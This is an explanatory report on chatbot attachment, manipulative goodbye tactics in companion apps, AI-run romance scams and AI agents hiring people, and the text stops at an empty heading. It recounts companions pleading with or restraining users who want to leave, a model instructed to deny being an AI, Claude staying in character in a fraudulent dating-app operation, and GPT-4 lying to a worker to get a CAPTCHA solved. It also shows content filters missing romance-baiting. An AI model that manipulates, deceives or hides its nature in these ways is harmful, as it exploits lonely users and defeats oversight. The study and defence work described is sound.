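In ordinary speech, someone who misses a chatbot is attached to it, but psychologists often use the word more strictly, for bonds like that between a child and a parent. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classic criteria for such a bond. The attached person seeks closeness to the other, especially when upset, and finds separation distressing. The other is a safe haven that offers comfort and a secure base that gives the person confidence to explore the world.

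Attachment can form when support goes in only one direction, as it does between a parent and a small child. So a chatbot's lack of feelings does not rule out attachment, which depends on how the person behaves. Lonely users report that chatbots comfort them, and many return to the chatbot when they are upset. Separation also appears to distress some users. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* reviews studies of people whose companion chatbot changed or disappeared after an update, and some of them described grief or the loss of a lifeline.

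The case is weakest for the secure base, because neither the steering study nor the MIT trial tested whether a chatbot gives people the confidence to try new things or meet others. Heavy users in the MIT trial saw other people less, the opposite of what a secure base should encourage, but this result is only a correlation.

Some researchers nevertheless think that people may become more strongly attached to chatbots than to other people. Harvard D3, a research institute, summarises an argument that companions are "hyper attachment objects" because they respond immediately, affirm the user and almost never reject anyone. In one study it describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives. However, closeness alone does not meet the classic criteria for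 attachment, and people with an active Replika companion are not typical of those who try one.

One way to tell whether someone is attached to a chatbot or just finds it useful is to ask whether a replacement would do. Someone who relies on a chatbot for spreadsheets should be content with another that does them equally well, whereas blaked wanted to preserve Charlotte in particular. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for lasting distress when a particular companion changes or disappears, but presents it as an idea to test, not an established syndrome. It also describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, with questions about emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and whether AI deserves respect.

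Addiction differs from attachment, since a person can be attached without losing control of their behaviour. Neuroscience News reports on an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or neglected work and relationships. Their distress may be serious, but AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. Posts by people who already suspect they are addicted also can't show how common the problem is.

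Questionnaires do not yet reliably distinguish emotional attachment to a chatbot from practical reliance on it, because many adapt questions about addiction to smartphones or social media. A student who panics when ChatGPT fails the night before a deadline may score high on withdrawal without feeling any affection for it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli, 2026) describes the field as fragmented and calls for scales designed for AI, more experiments, and more studies that follow people over time.

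*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) examined 22 empirical studies of chatbot use and dependence. Yan graded the evidence as weaker in sixteen studies, moderate in six and strong in none. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have chosen or graded the studies differently. Researchers have shown that some people miss a chatbot, grieve for it or struggle to stop using it. The main gap is that they have not established how often these experiences occur in the same person or whether they amount to a distinct disorder.

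## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

When people find it hard to stop talking to a companion chatbot, the app may be part of the reason. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that there were 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. The paper examined the interfaces of five popular apps and found many dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards what benefits the company.

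A companion's replies can also discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companions write when a user says goodbye.

### Why the goodbye matters

Someone who types "gtg" ("got to go") to a companion app reveals that they are about to leave while the app can still try to change their mind, whereas closing a weather app gives no such warning. Politeness also makes it awkward to leave a conversation while the other side is still talking.

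The researchers measured how often people say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions. At least one appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% of those with the wellness companion Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Among very long conversations, the share sometimes exceeded 50%. Part of that increase may be due to the search covering every message, since a longer conversation has more places where a word like "goodbye" could appear.

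### An audit of six apps

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
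| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraining the user in words | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
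| Ignoring the goodbye | "So what's your favourite film?" (invented example) | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish never used any of the tactics. The researchers had included it as a contrast because it focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

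The other five apps averaged 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives this as the rate for all 1,200 farewells, but the rate with Flourish included is 31%. The abstract also calls the farewells real, although no actual user was trying to leave. Because every conversation was new and short, the audit doesn't show how companions respond to someone who has confided in them for a year.

### Designed or learned

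De Freitas and colleagues collected replies but not the instructions or training behind them, so they can't tell whether anyone designed the tactics. A developer might have told the companion to keep people talking, or a model might have learned to plead because its training rewarded long conversations or because lovers in fiction often plead.

Users may be responsible for some of the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users of such services can create their own. A character described as jealous will probably object when someone leaves, even if the company didn't intend it.

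Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to discourage users from leaving. But it differs from the other apps in its purpose and ownership, and it sold no premium extras at the time, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, reports that thirteen researchers at a 2025 workshop placed the pursuit of engagement near the boundary between deliberate design and by-product.

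Interviews give a better idea of what happens in longer relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it feared he would stop talking to it once his life improved. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision.

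When another woman tried to leave a Character.AI character who had begun to criticise her clothes, he threatened to kill himself. A user had based him on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from a plan to retain customers. It still frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. There were only sixteen participants, recruited mostly through online communities, so their accounts don't establish how common such experiences are.

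### What people do after a manipulative goodbye

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,458 Americans. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye as instructed. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

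The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
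| Pressing for an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurting the companion | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The researchers report up to 14 times as much engagement, and the average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16. These ratios are large mainly because hardly anyone wrote anything after the app replied with an ordinary farewell. The most effective tactic added an average of between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

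Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, and in about three quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite about it. When Jessie wrote that it was afraid of being left alone again, one participant reassured it by writing, "You have been more than enough".

People also had less reason to leave than they would at home, because they were in a paid study and said goodbye when the software told them to. Someone who has to catch a train would probably find it easier to ignore Jessie's "one more thing".

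### Curiosity, anger and guilt

The second experiment tested whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves, which would make it harder to call the tactics manipulative. The 1,160 participants received either an ordinary farewell or the "one more thing" message. Those who received the "one more thing" message rated their curiosity 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who received the ordinary farewell, but expected about the same enjoyment.

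The other tactics worked partly by making people angry. Angrier participants wrote more, for instance to tell Jessie that it was being creepy, but anger did not explain why people spent longer in the chat. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for curiosity because the researchers did not control how angry each person became. Participants also rated their feelings only after the conversation, when they may have been trying to make sense of what they had done.

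Guilt explained none of the effect, even when Jessie said it needed the participant. The researchers had thought this might happen, because people rarely feel responsible for someone they met 15 minutes ago. Guilt may matter more in long relationships. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises De Freitas's later argument that companions seem to need care as well as give it, so users come to feel responsible for them. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it.

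The "one more thing" message worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, which suggests that a chatbot can briefly hold someone's attention without a good argument or an emotional bond. Both conversations were short, though, so the experiment can't show whether months of intimacy would strengthen the effect.

### What it costs the company

Some tactics could drive customers away. People who read the restraint message or the plea not to leave were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and they saw the company as more deserving of a lawsuit. Pressing for an answer also made people more inclined to quit, but the effect was weaker.

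The "one more thing" message was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation, and it had no detectable downside for the company. De Freitas's participants rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, so they seem to have noticed the manipulation to some extent without holding it against the company. This partly conflicts with his suggestion, in an interview with Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation.

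A company that dropped only the tactics its customers complained about would keep the most effective one. The drawbacks for the company are also less certain than the benefits, because participants were imagining an app they had never used. Someone who has used a companion app for a year may find a clingy message touching, or may tolerate it to avoid losing the relationship.

### When the company changes the companion

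Users may struggle to leave a companion that the company can change or remove overnight. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), active Replika users said they expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a 2026 study by De Freitas and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* that looked at two changes to chatbots. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Adults outside Italy lost it too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

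The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for the two products, from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika community and 15% in the ChatGPT community also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

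An earlier survey of Replika users links the distress more directly to the change in personality. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that users who felt their companion's identity had changed mourned more and had worse mental health. It also notes that negative posts stayed more common for nearly a month.

These studies can't show how many users grieved. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most, and an upset user may post several times. The researchers also measured the words people used, not whether they were ill.

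Still, the two episodes show how much power the company has over attached users. In response to protests, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again, but then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The company could presumably also have changed what the chatbot recommended or which opinions it expressed, but neither study tested whether grieving users would have gone along with that.

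Changing a chatbot can hurt its users even when there are good reasons for the change. Replika's change followed a warning about children, and a less sycophantic ChatGPT should give more honest answers. A law that limited how much companions discourage users from leaving might upset the people most attached to them. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had designed an ending that gave users closure. It proposes companions that teach skills for human relationships, so that users keep something useful when the chatbot is gone.

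### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

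De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics match the Act's description of manipulation, but they do not discuss its requirement of significant harm. A guilt-inducing message that delays someone by a minute would probably not meet that requirement, but a companion that pleaded with a depressed user every night until they stopped sleeping might. Under the Act's introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm, so it could not escape the ban simply by showing that the model had learned to plead without being instructed to.

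Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This would not stop a companion app from making users feel guilty for leaving, because it can identify itself as an AI and still beg them to stay. *KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that in a German consumer association's test, Meta AI wrote as though it had shared a meal with the user in a kitchen. It concludes that European law so far offers little protection against manipulation.

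### California and New York

California's SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, deals with companion chatbots. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), says the bill aims to address "emotional manipulation risks", but the main duties it imposes concern disclosure, suicide and children. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, an operator must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the companion from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

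The law therefore would not cover a companion that only makes users feel guilty for leaving. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The suicide protocol might still cover the most extreme responses to a goodbye, such as the Character.AI character's threat to kill himself.

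SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. In September 2026, California added protections for children that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit may end a conversation despite a companion app's messages urging the user to stay, but the new protections apply only to children.

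New York's law took effect in November 2025, before California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the two laws' transparency and safety provisions as similar. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither requirement would prevent a companion app from making someone feel guilty for leaving.

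Most chatbot bills in other American states also focus on disclosure, according to Karpas. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that nearly all users already know they are talking to a chatbot. The experiments on political persuasion support this objection, since an AI label made almost no difference, but revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect. Neither SB 243 nor New York's law requires a comparable notice for companions, which would tell users that the chatbot's goodbye message is meant to keep them in the app.

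General consumer law may reach some cases that these laws miss. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* argues that a companion that pressured people to act against their own interests would violate existing protections against undue influence. According to Chen and Hiniker, the dating-site company Match Group drew in people looking for romance with messages that someone was interested in them, and a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts its deceptive advertising. But that case concerned false claims about other people's interest. A court would still have to decide whether "Please don't leave" is unlawful pressure when the user can close the app at any time.

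### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft requires providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and forbids them from obstructing users who want to leave. If a user asks to stop, for example with a button or a keyword, the service must stop promptly. Providers also may not make psychological control or dependence a design goal, or use "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions.

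Of the four sets of rules, this draft would apply most directly to companions that make users feel guilty for leaving. A companion that answered "I'm logging off" with "I need you" would have continued the conversation after a request to end it, and nobody would have to prove significant harm to the user. A provider could still argue that a casual goodbye is not a formal request to stop, or that one sad sentence doesn't obstruct anybody. The draft is also not binding, so users' protection depends on the final wording and how strictly the regulator enforces it.

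## Romance scams conducted by language models

A company that openly runs a companion app has to follow disclosure rules, but a fraudster can ignore them and pretend that the companion is human. Scammers also ask for much more than a longer chat. Romance scams are therefore the most direct test of whether a bond formed only through text can lead people to act against their own interests.

Such a bond can form without AI. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes Jean Booth, an American who texted with a "boyfriend" called Donnie for eight months. They never met or spoke on the phone. By the day he was due to fly in, her life had fallen apart, largely because of him, and she had moved into her father's house. Part of her knew he would not come. Hours later he wrote that he was stuck and in danger, and he asked her again for money.

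### How the fraud works and what it costs

In romance-baiting, scammers build intimacy with a victim through messages and then steer them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides the fraud into three stages. Scammers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then message the rest daily for weeks or months, posing as a friend or romantic partner. Once a victim trusts them, a senior colleague takes over and promotes an investment platform that displays invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the scammers demand fees or freeze the account.

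Official statistics have no category that exactly matches romance scams conducted by language models. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud in the United States, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, losses rose 38% in a year, and people over 60 lost more than half of the money. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports, recorded over 70,000 romance scams and $1.47 billion in losses for 2025, according to the journalists' network ICIJ (2026).

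The FBI may instead count a romance-baiting victim under investment fraud. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost $7.2 billion, though some of that fraud involved no romance. It also reports that complaints mentioning AI accounted for just over $19 million, or about 2%, of romance scam losses. That figure is a poor measure of how often scammers use AI, because it depends on victims noticing the AI.

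All these totals leave out people who never report their losses. The Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 fraud victims aged 32 to 90, who had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. They included academics and IT professionals.

### Who writes the messages

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. Many operations occupy guarded compounds where workers face violence if they miss their quotas.

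The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using insiders' accounts, floor plans that survivors sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. They found that 87% of the division worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Almost all of this work is writing messages from scripts and playbooks, so the researchers think language models could take it over.

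From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and used it to translate their own messages or make them sound more educated. None described a model running the whole trust-building stage alone. The insiders said the main reason was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Managers also kept the final stage for their most skilled staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

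The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the interviews can't show what share of all scam operations use AI. The 87% figure also comes from a single division. But other witnesses give similar accounts. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan man who spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar–Thai border describes seeing criminals use AI there.

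The Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) profiles Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift, he used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people at once. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month.

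### A week of texting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win trust without a human worker. Thirty-two volunteers from a university community and related networks enrolled, and 22 finished. Participants agreed to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and thought both were human.

One partner was a member of the research team who had six hours of training. The other was a program that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and planning. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the conversations had to stay platonic. The program wrote short, informal messages, waited before replying and kept notes on earlier conversations. It also had instructions to deny being an AI.

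At the end, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 to 5, for example whether they could confide in that partner. The statements came from three established questionnaires on trust and connection, and the researchers averaged the answers into a trust score. The model's score was higher (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 7 out of 1,000 such experiments.

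The model did best on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). Its lead in seeming reliable could be due to chance (p = 0.076). One participant called the model "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive".

The model may have done better partly because it was more available. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary work, whereas the model could answer everyone all day. Real scammers have months of practice and may fear a beating for missing a quota, so the experiment shows that a model can outperform briefly trained university staff, but not whether it can outperform a scammer.

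### Ten people and four people

On the seventh day, each participant received a request from each partner to install a harmless app. The researchers report that 46% of the 22 participants (about ten people) installed it for the model and 18% (about four) for the human.

The experiment was small, so its results are very uncertain. With thousands of similar people, the share complying with the model could plausibly have been anywhere from 27% to 65%, and the share complying with the human anywhere from 7% to 39%.

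The same people received both requests, so a fairer test looks only at those who granted one and refused the other. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but there are limits to what is possible. Suppose all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. Then six people complied only with the model and nobody complied only with the human. If the partners were equally persuasive, this would be like tossing a coin six times and getting the same side every time:

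2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

At the other extreme, nobody installed both apps, so ten people complied only with the model and four only with the human. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. The difference in compliance may therefore be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the difference in trust.

The requests also differed, as the model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. Two days earlier, the model's character had mentioned helping a friend improve the productivity app. Some participants may have wanted a productivity app more than a puzzle app. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half the participants.

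It is also unclear how much the week of conversation contributed, because nobody received the request from a partner they had only just met. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, and participants may have installed an app because they trusted the university. Both percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a stranger, although trust in the university can't easily explain why the model did better.

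### From an app to a person's savings

Installing a free app takes a minute, and the user can delete it afterwards. A person who would do this for a friendly acquaintance may still refuse to send that acquaintance $500. The 46% rate therefore does not measure how many people would hand their savings to a chatbot, and Gressel and colleagues say that their rates do not predict financial losses.

Still, real victims usually start with a small investment rather than their savings. They see a profit and often manage to withdraw some money before the scammers press them for more. By then a human specialist has normally taken over. The experiment reasonably imitates the earlier stage, when a worker only has to gain the victim's trust.

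A scam can also be profitable with a tiny success rate. Koorimannil targeted 50,000 people in a month. If 1 in 1,000 of them, an invented rate, lost the $40,000 that the FBI's figures imply for an average romance complaint, 50 people would lose a total of $2 million. An experiment with 22 people can't measure this danger because it could easily miss a weakness that affects even one person in 100.

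Seven days is short compared with eight months, and participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas real targets can block a stranger after the first message. On the other hand, the volunteers were mostly well educated and probably used to digital technology, while scammers look for people who are lonely and trusting.

### Doubts about the partner

Some participants suspected the model. One asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, but believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. When the model forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, people accepted an ordinary excuse about forgetfulness.

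After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know an AI was involved. The question was also easier than the one participants faced during the week, because they only had to choose the more machine-like of two partners rather than wonder whether either was a machine.

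### Cases from 2026

Two AI companies have described operations in which models talked to targets directly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes the larger one. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters that ran on Anthropic's Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI characters, to handle video calls and follow users on social media.

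The studio made money by selling users the right to send more messages, which differs from the usual form of romance-baiting. Anthropic does not say how much users spent. The case shows that one operator can run thousands of artificial courtships at once, and that people are still useful mainly for convincing users that their supposed partner exists.

The second case combined romance with a fraud in which victims pay to complete "tasks". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes advertisements for a fake dating service that led Indonesian men to a flirtatious AI receptionist. Human workers and automated messages then persuaded the men to make larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its evidence comes mostly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and the company could not verify their claims. OpenAI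 also thinks well-targeted advertising did much to draw people in, so the quality of the conversation only partly explains the scam's success.

Cost may no longer keep scammers from using language models. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested AI-run romance scams in a simulated online environment. Very small models were not capable enough to run a scam alone, and the leading models' safeguards prevented misuse. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, were capable and easy to misuse, and they cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. A year or two earlier, insiders had told Gressel and colleagues that cost was an obstacle. However, the simulation leaves out some of the difficulties of deceiving real people.

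### Why content filters miss friendly conversations

Companies that build chatbots can run each message through a content filter, a program that looks for harmful text. Gressel and colleagues tested three such filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues written by GPT-4.1. The dialogues covered seven days and stopped before any request for money. Three experts on the fraud checked 40% of them. The researchers also tested the filters on conversations from tax scams and online shopping scams, and on harmless chats. A dialogue counted as flagged if the filter flagged at least one message.

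| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmless chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's abstract says the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues, although the table shows that they flagged some. The researchers read the flagged dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake. In one, OpenAI's filter classified affectionate teasing as harassment.

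Long conversations also give a filter more chances to make mistakes. These dialogues had between 210 and 350 turns. If a filter wrongly flags one message in 1,000, it will flag about a quarter of 280-message conversations, even when no one is planning a fraud.

OpenAI's and Google's filters were built to find abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. Meta's result is more informative because its filter recognised most of the tax and shopping scams, where the scammer makes threats or asks for money, but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting dialogues. Asking how someone slept or remembering that their mother is ill is harmless in itself. The conversation's fraudulent purpose only becomes clear much later, and if a human takes over at that point, the model may never write a suspicious sentence.

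Gressel and colleagues suggest checking whole conversations for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This should work better than judging one message at a time, but scams are rare, so even an accurate detector could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 long, friendly conversations is a scam, and that a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 scams but wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

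### Models that deny being AI

Another possible safeguard is for a model to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions from their experiment, then asked each model five questions an ordinary person might ask, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 replies identified the model as an AI.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and *Cheap Date?* found the safeguards of current leading models robust. But in the dating-app case of April 2026, Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, its written reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but Claude still answered as the character. One possible explanation is that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Safeguards that depend on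 detecting a scam may not help when the operator hides it from the model.

A company could train its models to say they are AI when asked, whatever the operator instructs. But many people want a model to play a human character, for instance in a game or when practising for a job interview, so the model would have to judge whether the person asking already knows it is AI. Even a model that always disclosed it was AI would not stop a worker from copying its replies into WhatsApp, because the victim's question would reach the worker first. Scammers can also switch to an open model and train it to claim to be human.

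Gressel and colleagues propose that suspicious users give their chat partner a task that people find easy and models find hard, such as certain counting puzzles. This advice may become outdated as models improve. It would also fail whenever a real person can step in, as the gig workers in the dating apps did.

### Watching accounts and payments

Scams leave traces outside the conversation, which matter because one romantic chat looks much like another. Few honest customers run thousands of characters that all have instructions to hide that they are AI. The dating-app studio also spread its activity across many throwaway accounts and routed payments around the app stores. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. Such checks work only on models that a company hosts, so they don't protect people from an open model running on a scammer's own computer.

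Every scam eventually needs the victim's money, however it produces its messages. *Cheap Date?* suggests that future scammers will probably use open models, which makes this last step more important. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that victims of the fastest-growing frauds send the money themselves, by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The criminals then commonly move it through "mule" accounts, which belong to recruits who often don't understand what they are involved in. A bank can therefore look for a customer who suddenly sends large sums to a new recipient, or an account that receives money from many strangers and immediately passes it on.

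The same paper studies language models that pose as victims and get scammers to reveal information such as where they want the money sent. According to the paper, scammers will probably respond by using AI to tell real victims from fake ones.

Tools for victims depend on the victims' cooperation. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) presents a chatbot that reads messages a user enters and names the stage of a romance scam they resemble. This could help someone who is unsure, but the paper notes that victims often keep the relationship secret out of embarrassment. A bank's warning has a similar weakness, because a customer in love may insist on making the payment. Jean Booth doubted that Donnie would come but waited for him anyway. The account that receives the money can be frozen even if the victim still believes in the relationship.

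## AI systems that pay people to do tasks

An AI system that already has money can pay people to act for it, without having to change their minds or win their affection. This differs from romance scams, in which scammers use conversation to take money from people.

### Two early cases

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get help from people. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, GPT-4 asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

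A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because GPT-4 could not use a browser, though people often retell the story as if GPT-4 had hired the worker by itself. The lie may also have been unnecessary, since the worker might have solved the puzzle for a robot at the same price.

A year later, people sent money to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, ran it on the social network X, where it posted crude jokes and promoted an invented religion. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a gift. That autumn, strangers sent it units of a new cryptocurrency named after one of its jokes. The chatbot promoted the currency, the price rose sharply, and its holdings were soon worth more than a million dollars. But Ayrey approved its posts and controlled the money, and many of the strangers probably hoped that the publicity would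 make them rich.

### How RentAHuman works

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace meant for AI agents to hire people, in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). AI agents are language models connected to software tools so that they can carry out tasks with little supervision. On most freelance sites, customers click through web pages. RentAHuman also takes requests directly from other software, so an agent can search for people by skill, location and price by itself. Someone still has to connect the agent to the site and give it money.

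Suppose an AI agent is checking a list of suppliers and can't tell whether one of the shops exists. It follows the steps in RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* and posts the task with a location, a budget and the proof it wants, such as a photograph of the shopfront. People apply, and the agent or its owner chooses one. The worker goes to the address and uploads the photograph. The site holds the fee in escrow until the customer approves the photograph, then releases it to the worker.

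Early offers included $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that workers received stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency. By July, the site used card payments and bank transfers, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

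### Many profiles and few jobs

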